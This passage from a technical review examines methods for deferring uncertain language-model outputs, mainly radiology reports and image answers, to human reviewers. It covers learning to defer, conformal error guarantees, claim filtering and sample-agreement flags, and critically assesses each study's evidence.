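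Learning-to-defer methods estimate this difference from data. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from the combined cost of the model and expert. If all errors cost the same and review is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If deferral instead has a constant cost regardless of what the expert does, the best rule becomes Chow's rule.

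A computer can't easily minimise the total cost directly, so Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier with one extra output, "defer". For a case with true label $y$ and expert answer $m$, the training loss is

$$-\ln q_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\ln q_{\text{defer}},$$

where the $q$ are the probabilities the network gives to the labels and to "defer". The first term rewards the right label, and the second rewards deferral whenever the expert was right. They proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss leads to the best rule. Training everything together also lets a small model concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong.

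One study tested the method on chest X-rays with simulated experts. One expert was always right when the image showed support devices, such as tubes, and right 70% of the time otherwise. For five findings, the best AUROC of the classifier and expert combined was 0.016 to 0.043 higher with the method than with separate models estimating each one's chance of being right. When the expert was right 70% of the time on every image, modelling the expert separately was no better than using the classifier's confidence alone. Modelling the human is worth the extra work only if their reliability varies between cases in a way the system can predict.

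Better overall accuracy can also hide harm to one group. In another of their experiments, a classifier and a simulated expert labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. False alarm rates for tweets in African-American English and other tweets differed by 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the expert. When the system decided whether to defer by comparing their confidence, the difference rose to 0.449.

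Results with real radiologists are less encouraging. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read for a public dataset. The AI was right on 92.0% of labels and the radiologists on 91.9%. Learning to defer gave 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. It beat both on two larger sets, with 95.0% and 95.3%, but the researchers had simulated the AI's predictions for those sets.

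### Deferring part of a text

These methods choose who gives a single label, but a generated report may need help with only one passage. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) proposes two ways to defer part of a text. In token-level deferral, a program decides before each token whether the model or the expert should write it, and the model continues from whatever the expert wrote. In one-time deferral, the program picks a point after which the expert writes the rest of the text.

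They tested both on news summaries of up to 20 tokens, with a larger language model as the expert. They measured the area under the curve of quality loss against the number of deferred tokens. Compared with random deferral, their token-level method reduced this area by 7.6%, out of a possible 15.5%. A simple threshold on token probability reduced it by 5.5%, and no method that deferred whole summaries reduced it by more than 0.4%. One-time deferral reduced it by 2.4% on average, but the results varied so much between runs that this may not be a real improvement.

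The savings would probably be smaller with a human expert. A language model can supply one token mid-sentence with little computation, whereas a radiologist must open the images and read the draft before adding a word. One-time deferral is easier to imagine, such as having a radiologist write the conclusion after the model describes the findings, but any error in the model's part would remain unless the radiologist checked it.

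### Learning during use

A human answer can be useful even when it is wrong. If a radiologist measures every lung nodule as 2 mm too large, ordinary deferral would count the measurements as errors and stop asking the radiologist, although subtracting 2 mm would make them accurate. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns such corrections as it runs. In each round, it decides whether an expert's answer is worth the fee and chooses a correction before seeing the answer. Early corrections are poor and make the expert look less useful than better ones would, so the system allows for this to avoid giving up on the expert too soon.

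On four test streams, the method had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. It predicts numbers, so it could apply to measurements but not directly to a written report. It also needs the true outcome after every round, even when it consulted no expert. Hospitals rarely have this information, because nobody checks most released reports against a later scan or diagnosis.

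### What the methods need to know about the reviewers

| Method | Information about the human side |
|---|---|
| Cost rule | Cost of a review and average error rate after review |
| Fixed capacity | Number of reviews the department can do |
| Queue-aware deferral (Saketos and colleagues) | Speed of review, cost of waiting, and results of finished reviews |
| Learning to defer (Mozannar and Sontag) | Experts' answers and the true answers for the same cases |
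| Partial deferral (Rayan and Tewari) | What the expert would write from different points in a text, or an estimate of its cost |
| Deferral with corrections (Montreuil and colleagues) | The expert's answer when consulted, and the true outcome in every round |

Learning to defer requires true answers to compare with the expert's, but in radiology the reference is usually a radiologist's own report. If the same report serves as both the expert's answer and the truth, the expert always appears correct, and the system can't learn where the expert makes mistakes. Learning to defer therefore needs an independent standard, such as a panel of radiologists or a follow-up scan.

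A system may be able to learn when to defer without expert answers for every case. In an experiment with everyday photographs, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict human mistakes on 50,000 others. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a simulated average human labeller.

Individual reviewers also differ. Sun and colleagues had readings from ten radiologists, who had not all read the same images. Modeling them individually would have required a separate model for each, so they pooled the readings into one artificial reader. A hospital that did the same would learn how its radiologists perform on average, but not how the one on duty performs.

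### Guided deferral

In ordinary deferral, the human receives the hard cases without help. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, see this as a weakness and propose that the machine offer guidance instead of ready-made decisions. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, object that humans would still have to handle every case. Their guided deferral system decides the cases it is confident about and sends the others to a human with its reasons. Under the cost rule, good guidance should lower $h$.

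The system doesn't write reports. It answers yes-or-no questions about the spinal MRI reports from the previous section, which radiologists had already written. The dataset has 100 reports, with questions about three types of narrowing at six levels of the spine, which makes 1,800 examples. For each question, the system works as follows:

1. A language model with 13 billion parameters writes the best reason to think the narrowing is present, the best reason to think it isn't, a conclusion and a probability. The prompt forbids a probability of exactly 50%.
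2. A small neural network reads the language model's final-layer activations, averaged over all the tokens of its answer, and produces a second probability.
3. The program averages the two. If the written probability is 0.60 and the second is 0.20, the average is 0.40 and the answer is no.
4. Confidence is the distance from 0.5, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1. The least confident cases go to a human.

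The program can rank cases by one probability and answer them with another. When it deferred fewer than 5% of cases, it did best by ranking with the second probability and answering with the average of the written and second probabilities, although the evidence for this advantage was weak. On 540 test examples, the F1 score was 0.88 for the written probability, 0.93 for the second and 0.94 for the average.

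Strong and colleagues trained the small model on answers from a 70-billion-parameter version, which had up to ten attempts per example to match the correct label. After training, the small model slightly outperformed the large one. The small model needs only about 6 GB of graphics memory, so a hospital could run it without sending patient data elsewhere.

In one example, the report describes narrowing of the opening through which a nerve leaves the spine, with pressure on the nerve. The guidance gives this as the reason for a diagnosis of foraminal stenosis, the medical term for this narrowing. The reason against is that the report doesn't mention foraminal stenosis at that level, and the probability is 60%. This reason concerns the report's wording, not the patient's spine. A specialist would see this at once, but a novice might not.

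The pilot study had 20 participants, all researchers with biomedical backgrounds who did not specialise in spinal disorders. They first saw example cases and information about the model's accuracy. Each then answered the 30 questions about which the system was least confident, roughly 5% of the test examples, in random order. Participants moved on to the next question if their answer matched the model's; otherwise they learned of the disagreement, saw the guidance and could change their answer.

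Every participant was more accurate after guidance than before. On average, guided participants also did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their minds depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply following it.

The design leaves some doubt about whether the model's reasons helped, because participants saw them when they learned that the model disagreed, and no comparison group learned only of the disagreement. On a yes-or-no question, a prompt to look again might be enough to correct some mistakes. The procedure also can't correct an error that the participant and the model share, because the participant then sees no guidance. Specialists, who make fewer mistakes in reading such reports, might gain less.

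Sun and colleagues later made the guidance optional. Their system can answer alone or send the case to a radiologist, with or without the AI's suggestion. On the 324 chest X-rays, radiologists who always saw the AI's suggestion were right on 92.3% of labels. The system reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases.

That is a large gain, but the system was just as accurate when its only input was the name of the finding. From the name alone, it can only assign each of the 14 findings to the AI, the radiologist or the radiologist with AI. It learned who is better at recognising an enlarged heart, for example, but not which patient's X-ray needs a second look.

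## Can a threshold guarantee a maximum error rate?

Few hospitals know what an error or a review costs, so many would rather limit the error rate directly, for example by requiring that at most 5% of released reports are wrong. The threshold then has to keep the selective risk at or below 5% for future patients, whose reports nobody has checked. A calibration set can provide evidence that it will, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many labelled cases the set holds and how the hospital uses them.

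### Tuning the threshold on past cases

The simplest method is to try every threshold on the calibration set and keep the one that releases the most texts with an error rate within the target. Suppose a threshold of 0.85 releases 200 calibration reports, of which 8 are wrong. The error rate is 4%, so the threshold meets a 5% target. If every lower threshold gives an error rate above 5%, the hospital adopts 0.85.

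But 200 reports are only a sample. If the true error rate were 7%, a sample of that size would contain 8 or fewer errors about one time in twenty. So the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 7%.

Searching for the best threshold adds to the problem because it favours thresholds that look safe by chance. If twenty unsafe thresholds each had a 5% chance of looking safe, and their samples were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked safe. Real thresholds share most of their reports, so the chance is lower, but still above 5%.

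Showing that a system meets a strict error target takes a lot of data. If the true error rate is $\alpha$, the probability of finding no errors in $n$ released texts is $(1-\alpha)^n$. For a rate of 1%, this falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches 299. A hospital that wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its released reports are wrong needs to check about 300 of them and find no errors, and more than that if it finds any.

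| Error rate to rule out | Released texts needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only released texts count towards these numbers. If the threshold releases a fifth of all reports, it takes about 1,500 labelled reports to get 299 released ones. ConRad gave its highest confidence to 53 test sentences, too few to show an error rate below 5% even if all 53 had been right.

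### Adding a confidence bound

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The user picks a maximum error rate $\alpha$ and a probability $\delta$, often 5% or 10%, that the calibration data will mislead. The chosen threshold $\hat\tau$ then satisfies

$$P\bigl(R(\hat\tau)\le\alpha\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over random draws of the calibration set. If many hospitals each collected their own set and used $\delta=5\%$, at most about one in twenty would get a threshold whose true error rate is above $\alpha$.

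For each threshold, the program calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing as few errors as it did, or fewer, if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is below $\alpha$. The table shows invented results for a target of 5%.

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Error rate | p-value | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
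| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.018 | 4.1% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 0.33 | 7.1% |
| 0.80 | 250 | 15 | 6.0% | 0.81 | 9.1% |

The last column gives the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. This rate is below the target exactly when the p-value is below 0.05.

Because the program tests several thresholds, it has to limit the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, a p-value has to be 0.0125 or less, and none in the table is that low. Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The program tests the thresholds in an order set beforehand, usually from strict to lenient, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the hospital adopts 0.90. No correction is necessary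 because an unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence does, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Simple tuning would have set the threshold at 0.85, so in this example the procedure with the guarantee releases a quarter fewer reports. The result also depends on the starting threshold. If the strictest threshold released only 30 reports, all of them right, its p-value would be 0.21 and the procedure would stop without approving any threshold.

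Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide p-values for any loss between 0 and 1. A hospital could use them to limit the average shortfall in a graded measure such as GREEN, instead of the share of wrong reports.

### Conformal Alignment step by step

Conformal methods base their guarantees on how a new case ranks by score among the calibration cases. They assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so a new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds for any language model and any confidence score, although a system with a poor score will release few texts.

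Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, use this idea to pick the texts in a batch that can go out without review. Their method limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of released texts that fail a chosen standard of correctness. It works as follows:

1. The hospital defines what counts as a pass and checks a set of labelled texts against that standard.
2. On some of these texts, it trains a small model, such as a logistic regression, to predict from several uncertainty scores whether a text will pass. The output is the predicted score $\hat A$.
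3. The other labelled texts form the calibration set, of size $n$. For each new text $j$, the program counts the calibration texts that failed but scored at least as high, and computes a conformal p-value:

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ \text{text } i \text{ failed and } \hat A_i\ge\hat A_j\}}{n+1}.$$

4. The program sorts the p-values of the $m$ new texts from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. It releases the $k$ texts with the smallest p-values. This last step is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries.

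This invented example uses a calibration set of 99 reports, 20 of which failed, and a batch of ten new reports with a target of 10%. The table shows the six new reports with the highest predicted scores.

| New report | Predicted score | Failed calibration reports at or above it | p-value | Cut-off $\alpha k/m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
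| 4 | 0.89 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Assuming the remaining four reports also miss their cut-offs, report 4 is the last to meet its own, so the system releases reports 1 to 4. It includes reports 1 and 3 even though they miss their own cut-offs, because only the largest $k$ that meets its cut-off matters. Report 4's p-value of 0.04 means that about 4% of all cases are failures with a score at least this high. Ten new reports should contain about 0.4 such failures, which is 10% of the four released.

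The decision about one report therefore depends on the rest of the batch. If report 5 arrived alone, its cut-off would be 0.10 and it would go out. With batches of one, the method limits only the probability that a report both goes out and fails. A system that released a fifth of all reports and got half of those wrong would meet a 10% limit on that probability. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) defines separate limits for this total risk and for the risk per released text. A hospital that wants to limit the risk per released report has to collect reports into batches, and urgent reports can't wait for that.

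### Results on trivia questions and X-rays

Gui and colleagues first tested the method on trivia questions from TriviaQA, using two older open models. An answer passed if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. The uncertainty scores included P(True), semantic entropy, Deg and EigV, most of them computed from 20 sampled answers per question. The false discovery rate (FDR), averaged over 500 runs, was at or below every target from 5% to 95%.

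The share of correct answers released depended heavily on the language model. With everything released, about 25% of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's answers and 50% of OPT-13B's were wrong. At a target error rate of 5%, the method released up to half of LLaMA's correct answers and almost none of OPT's. For LLaMA, releasing half of the correct answers means releasing about 40% of all answers and deferring the rest, roughly 60% of which were correct.

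The researchers also tried releasing every answer with a P(True) of at least 95% for a 5% error target, and set thresholds for other targets the same way. This exceeded the error limit and released fewer correct answers.

For the X-ray test, the researchers trained a small model on MIMIC-CXR to write reports and sampled ten per image. The FDR again stayed within the target on average. The method released a smaller share of the good reports than of the good trivia answers, which the researchers attributed to the harder task and the model's limited training. They plot this share but give no figure for strict targets. The most useful uncertainty scores measured how many words the sampled reports had in common, and scores based on entailment did slightly worse.

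In both tests, 500 labelled cases were enough for most of the benefit. The researchers used 100 to tune the uncertainty scores, 250 to train the predictor and 150 for calibration. With 150 calibration cases, no p-value can be smaller than 1/151. As a result, the method must release at least 13% of a batch or nothing at a target of 5%, and at least two thirds or nothing at a target of 1%. A hospital with a 1% target would therefore need many more labelled reports unless its model was already very good.

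### What the guarantee does and doesn't cover

The limit applies to the average over all released reports, so the error rate for some groups of patients can exceed it. Suppose 90% of the reports describe healthy lungs and 2% of these are wrong, while the other 10% describe diseased lungs and 30% of these are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target.

An FDR is also an average over batches, and a batch with no released texts counts as having no errors. A system that releases nothing on half of all days and has a 10% error rate on the other half has an FDR of 5%. *Learn then Test* gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the selective risk itself, as well as the chance that an unrepresentative calibration set causes the risk to exceed that limit.

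New cases also have to resemble the calibration cases. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an update to the language model can break exchangeability. Including several X-rays of the same patient can also break it, so *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) kept only each patient's first examination.

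Bai and Jin extend their method to cases where some types of case become more common but the model's chance of error on each type stays the same. The program gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If it has to estimate these weights, the guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. The extension doesn't apply if an update causes the language model to make new mistakes on the same images, so the hospital would then have to label new cases.

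Even with exchangeable cases, the guarantee limits only what the standard of correctness counts as an error. In the X-ray experiment, a report passed if at least 12 of its 14 CheXbert labels matched those of the reference report. Suppose a patient's only abnormality is a pneumothorax and the draft describes a normal chest. The draft gets the "pneumothorax" and "no finding" labels wrong, but the other 12 match, so it passes even though the missed pneumothorax could kill the patient. If 95% of released reports meet this standard, the share that are safe to act on could be much lower.

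The standard can also be too strict. In the trivia test, LLaMA gave "Kit Kat Klub" as the name of the club in the film *Cabaret*. The reference answer was "KitKat", so the automatic comparison marked the answer wrong. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert and human judges can disagree, and suggest that future work use human verdicts.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues had two radiologists compare 970 MedGemma reports, ten for each of 97 patients, with the patients' X-rays. A report was acceptable only if no clinically relevant finding was wrong or missing, and 39% met this standard. The rank correlation with the radiologists' verdicts was −0.13 for a CheXbert F1 score and 0.70 for GREEN. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports used as references, so a draft could score lower for disagreeing with a reference that was itself wrong.

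The researchers then tested conformal methods, which provide a different guarantee. These methods give the doctor a set of drafts, and for 70% of patients at least one draft in the set should be acceptable. When the researchers calibrated one method, SCOPE-Gen, with CheXbert scores from other patients, 67% to 68% of the sets contained a draft that the radiologists accepted. With 97 patients, that shortfall could easily be due to chance. The CheXbert cut-off mattered more. The main test counted a draft as acceptable at an F1 of 0.4 or more, and when the researchers raised this to 0.6, no method could produce a usable set for the 70% target.

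The sets were also too large to be practical. SCOPE-Gen needed about five of the ten drafts when calibrated on CheXbert scores, and one version needed an average of 8.6 when calibrated on the radiologists' verdicts. A doctor would still have to find the acceptable draft among them, which is hardly less work than writing a report.

A graded standard avoids some of the problems of a pass-or-fail one. Bai and Jin used the same type of X-ray model as Gui and colleagues but measured risk as a weighted sum of missed and invented findings, so a hospital could weight missed findings more heavily. With 100 calibration cases, the average risk stayed within its limits. However, CheXbert still supplied the labels, so the problems with its accuracy and with incomplete reference reports remain.

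### COIN and UniCR

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) goes back to a single threshold that the hospital sets in advance. The method calculates the 95% upper bound from the earlier table and raises the permitted uncertainty for as long as the bound stays within the target. Like *Learn then Test*, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the selective risk on similar cases is below the target. The system can decide on each text as it arrives.

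On multiple-choice questions about common sense, with a target error rate of 15%, COIN released 85% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B, while Conformal Alignment released 49%. The target was easy to meet because the model got only about 16.5% of the questions wrong to begin with, so this gap may overstate COIN's advantage. The researchers report no stricter target.

The scoring also favoured COIN. The score was the share of correct answers released, but Wang and colleagues set it to zero in any trial where the test error rate exceeded the target. Conformal Alignment guarantees only that the average error rate stays within the target, so it can exceed the target in about half of all trials and still meet its guarantee. The scoring rule alone could account for most of the gap. It also helps explain why a looser upper bound, which releases fewer answers, sometimes scored better than the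 exact one. With the model Vicuna-13B and a target of 25%, the looser bound scored 0.92 and the exact one 0.79.

*Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) presents UniCR, which combines signals such as token probabilities, agreement between samples, support from retrieved documents and software test results into one calibrated probability. A hospital could set the threshold on this probability by simple tuning or by a conformal method. With a 5% target, the conformal method had average error rates of 4.8% to 5.3% across tasks, so 5% was not a maximum in practice. The paper reports coverage only relative to simple tuning. On long answers, the conformal threshold released 2 to 6 percentage points more.

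These results deserve little weight. The conformal formula, as printed, sets the confidence threshold so low that it would release about 95% of the wrong answers. The paper also lists placeholder e-mail addresses for eight of its nine authors.

### Removing or flagging doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that edits an answer instead of deferring it to a human. The method splits the answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. The paper's guarantee is that all the remaining claims are correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

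To set the threshold, the program looks at each calibration answer and finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are correct and stay correct at every higher one. An answer whose most confident false claim scores 0.7 needs a threshold just above 0.7. With $n$ calibration answers, the program sorts these values and takes the one in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

With 99 answers and $\alpha=10\%$, the chosen threshold is the 90th smallest of the values those answers need. If the new answer is exchangeable with the others, the value it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so the chance that the threshold is high enough is at least 90%.

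With GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on general questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics, while keeping most of the claims. It releases every answer, but deleting claims removes some detail. One in five biographies still contained a false claim.

An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so an empty report would satisfy the guarantee. Deleting claims can also break an argument. If the second step of a calculation is deleted, the third may no longer follow from the remaining text, even though it is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore filters claims so that the remaining text is coherent as well as factual.

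A system can flag doubtful sentences instead of withholding the whole text. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on summaries of five kinds of medical text, including hospital records and radiology findings. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence without a flag. On average, 6% to 13% did, depending on the type of text, and the system flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences. Meeting the same target by withholding whole summaries required rejecting 28% to 84% of them, including many with no unsupported sentences. Flagging is less work for the reviewer, but a human still has to look at nearly every summary that has a flag, so it saves reading time within a text more than it reduces the number of texts to review.

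The system also flags important source sentences that the summary seems to have left out. The target was to miss, on average, at most 15% of the true omissions in a document. GPT-5 labelled the calibration data, and by its labels the system missed 3.3% of omissions in a sample of 15 summaries of doctor-patient conversations. By the labels of two clinicians, it missed 6.7% and 21.0% in the same summaries. Whether the thresholds met the target therefore depended on who decided which sentences were important.

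## Does deferring uncertain output reduce errors in radiology?

In tests on stored radiology images, outputs that pass a confidence threshold contain fewer errors than the full set. The improvement is small for written reports and larger for short answers, though much of the gain for short answers comes from deferring the hardest kind of question. Almost none of these tests had a human take over the deferred cases, so they measure the error rate among accepted outputs (the selective risk) but not the overall error.

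### Withholding reports that vary between samples

Wang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a chest X-ray report by measuring its GREEN agreement with ten other samples from the same model. They tested the method on images from MIMIC-CXR, withholding a growing share of the reports, starting with the most uncertain. When they withheld 20% of the reports written by the model RaDialog, the average GREEN score of the remaining reports rose from 0.294 to about 0.32, a relative gain of 10%.

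The withheld fifth of reports must have had an average GREEN score of about 0.18, compared with 0.32 for the rest, so the uncertainty score did pick out worse reports. But the remaining reports were still poor, because a score of 0.32 corresponds to roughly two significant errors for every matched finding. A second model, trained on more X-rays, improved by 9.2%. Seven samples per image worked about as well as ten.

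The test uses GREEN both to compute the uncertainty score and to measure quality, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A good uncertainty score has a strongly negative correlation with quality. For RaDialog, the correlation was −0.53 when GREEN measured quality, but −0.41 with RadCliQ, a measure that combines RadGraph with word overlap. A much simpler uncertainty score, based on how many words the samples share, reached −0.39 with GREEN and −0.37 with RadCliQ. The GREEN-based score was therefore clearly better than the simpler one when GREEN measured quality, but only slightly better when RadCliQ did.

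The correlation also varied with the patient's condition. It was −0.68 for X-rays with no abnormal finding, −0.28 for those with a pleural effusion and −0.08 for those with a pneumothorax, where the uncertainty score was nearly useless for telling good reports from bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had too few examples to learn from, since only about 1% of its training cases had a pneumothorax. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a study of confidence in medical image models, cites a similar finding by other researchers that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when the average calibration error looks small.

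In 82.9% of RaDialog's reports, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%. The 82.9% is partly a product of the method, which assigns the highest possible uncertainty and the lowest possible accuracy to any sentence in which RadGraph finds no entities, such as "The patient is status post sternotomy". The two rankings therefore agree automatically for these sentences. The 59.1% matters more for deferral, because a hospital that releases text unread depends on the low-uncertainty sentences being right.

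Deleting uncertain sentences helped little. When the researchers removed the most uncertain 13% of sentences, RadGraph precision rose from 0.215 to 0.229, but recall fell from 0.180 to 0.172 and the GREEN score fell from 0.294 to 0.288. As they withheld more of the uncertain reports entirely, one common fabrication became rarer, namely references to earlier scans that the model had not been given. Withholding reports at random made no difference to these references.

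### RadFlag: counting sentences with little support

Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, score each sentence first and then decide about the report:

1. The model writes one report at a low temperature, which is the candidate for release, and ten more at a higher temperature.
2. For each sentence of the candidate, GPT-4 counts how many of the ten other reports support it. A sentence that differs only in a detail such as severity counts as supported. So does a normal finding that the other report leaves out, because radiologists often don't list normal findings.
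3. The program flags the sentence if too few reports support it. The cut-off was six out of ten for MedVersa, a model for several kinds of medical image, and four out of ten for RaDialog. Sentences with less support than that got a flag.
4. The program defers the whole report if it has at least two flagged sentences. The researchers also tried three and four.

A conformal method set the sentence cut-offs using 300 labelled reports, with a target that, on average, at most 5% of sentences would be accurate ones flagged by mistake. This guarantee limits needless flags but not the number of errors that go unflagged.

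The test used 208 other reports from MIMIC-CXR. GPT-4 also labeled the sentences, marking a sentence as hallucinated if the reference report did not fully support it.

| Sentences | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,428 | 1,355 |
| Hallucinated | 522 (37%) | 644 (48%) |
| Flagged | 201 | 214 |
| Flagged and hallucinated | 147 | 153 |
| Hallucinated share of the unflagged sentences | 31% | 43% |

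The flags were correct 73% of the time for MedVersa and 71% for RaDialog, but they covered only about a quarter of the hallucinated sentences. Nearly a third of MedVersa's unflagged sentences still lacked full support.

The next table shows what happened when the program used the flags to defer whole reports. The last two columns give the average number of hallucinated sentences per report.

| Model | Flagged sentences needed for deferral | Coverage | Released reports | Deferred reports |
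|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 2 | 73% | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| MedVersa | 3 | 88% | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| MedVersa | 4 | 95% | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| RaDialog | 2 | 71% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| RaDialog | 3 | 88% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| RaDialog | 4 | 94% | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Without deferral, reports averaged 2.5 hallucinated sentences for MedVersa and 3.1 for RaDialog. Deferring more than a quarter of the reports reduced the average per released report by about a quarter for MedVersa and about an eighth for RaDialog. Deferring by average token entropy worked less well on a similar set of MedVersa reports. When the 54 reports with the highest entropy out of 197 were deferred, the released reports still averaged 2.5 hallucinated sentences, compared with 3.2 in the deferred ones.

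Report length may explain some of RadFlag's result. A long report has more sentences that could be flagged and more that could be wrong, so a rule that counts flags will tend to release short reports. RaDialog's deferred reports mentioned more of the correct findings than its released ones, with a RadGraph entity recall of 0.262 compared with 0.232. Precision was almost the same, at 0.299 for deferred reports and 0.311 for released ones. For that model, the rule may have deferred longer reports more than worse ones. MedVersa's deferred reports, however, were clearly less precise than its released ones, at 0.279 compared with 0.410.

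GPT-4's verdicts are uncertain. Three clinicians checked 547 sentences and agreed with GPT-4 on 84% of them. GPT-4 accepted 47 of the 226 sentences that the clinicians considered unsupported. Zhang and colleagues also note that GPT-4 both scored and judged the sentences, so the same mistake could occur in both steps and make the method look more accurate than it is.

A hallucinated sentence may also be harmless. In Corbière and colleagues' CT reports with planted errors, radiologists rated 71% of the hallucinations as clinically insignificant, because an extra finding is often benign. A fall from 2.5 to 1.9 hallucinated sentences could therefore reduce harm a lot or hardly at all, depending on which sentences disappeared.

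Like Wang and colleagues' score, RadFlag was weak on a group of findings that includes some of the most urgent ones. It caught only 9 of MedVersa's 72 hallucinated sentences about the pleura, the lining of the lungs, where effusions and pneumothoraces occur, and 10 of RaDialog's 70. By comparison, it caught 54 of MedVersa's 141 hallucinated sentences about devices such as tubes and catheters.

### Semantic entropy on 706 image questions

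*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz et al., 2025) tested short answers instead of reports. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered 706 questions, each about a single image. Of these, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public test set with equal numbers of questions about the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 came from hospital cases in which four radiologists had confirmed the diagnosis.

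Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1 and grouped its own answers by meaning. It also gave one answer at a low temperature, which was graded as right or wrong. A medical student checked the answers and passed doubtful ones to two senior radiologists, so the grades are more reliable than in the studies that used only automatic judges.

The researchers used logarithms to base 10, which makes the highest possible entropy for 15 answers 1.18. They set a lenient cut-off at 0.6 and a strict one at 0.3, roughly half and a quarter of the maximum. The earlier example of ten answers about fluid around the lungs, which split seven, two and one, had an entropy of 0.80 nats, or 0.35 on this scale. The system would release that answer at the lenient cut-off and defer it at the strict one.

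| Model | Highest entropy released | Questions answered | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No limit | 706 | 100% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 | 71% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 | 47% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | No limit | 706 | 100% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 | 89% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 | 71% | 68.3% |

(The preprint prints 62.9% instead of 65.9%, and 63.8% instead of 68.3%. The figures in the table follow from its separate results for the two datasets and match the gains it lists.)

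The same threshold has a different effect on each model. GPT-4.1's answers vary less, so at 0.3 it answers as many questions as GPT-4o does at 0.6. A hospital that changed models would have to set the threshold again.

Much of the gain comes from answering fewer questions about abnormalities, which are harder. On VQA-Med, GPT-4o was right on 74% of the questions about scan type, plane and organ, but on only 14% of those about abnormalities. At the strict cut-off, it answered 294 of the 375 easier questions and 11 of the 125 about abnormalities, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. If its accuracy in each category had stayed the same, the total would still have risen to 73%. For GPT-4.1, refusing every abnormality question regardless of entropy would have given 80.0% accuracy on the remaining 375 questions, compared with 76.1% on the 373 that passed the entropy cut-off.

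That rule would be useless in a hospital, because doctors order scans to find abnormalities. On these questions the filter did badly:

| Model | Highest entropy released | Abnormality questions answered | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No limit | 125 | 17 | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 27 | 9 | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | No limit | 125 | 16 | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 75 | 12 | 16.0% |
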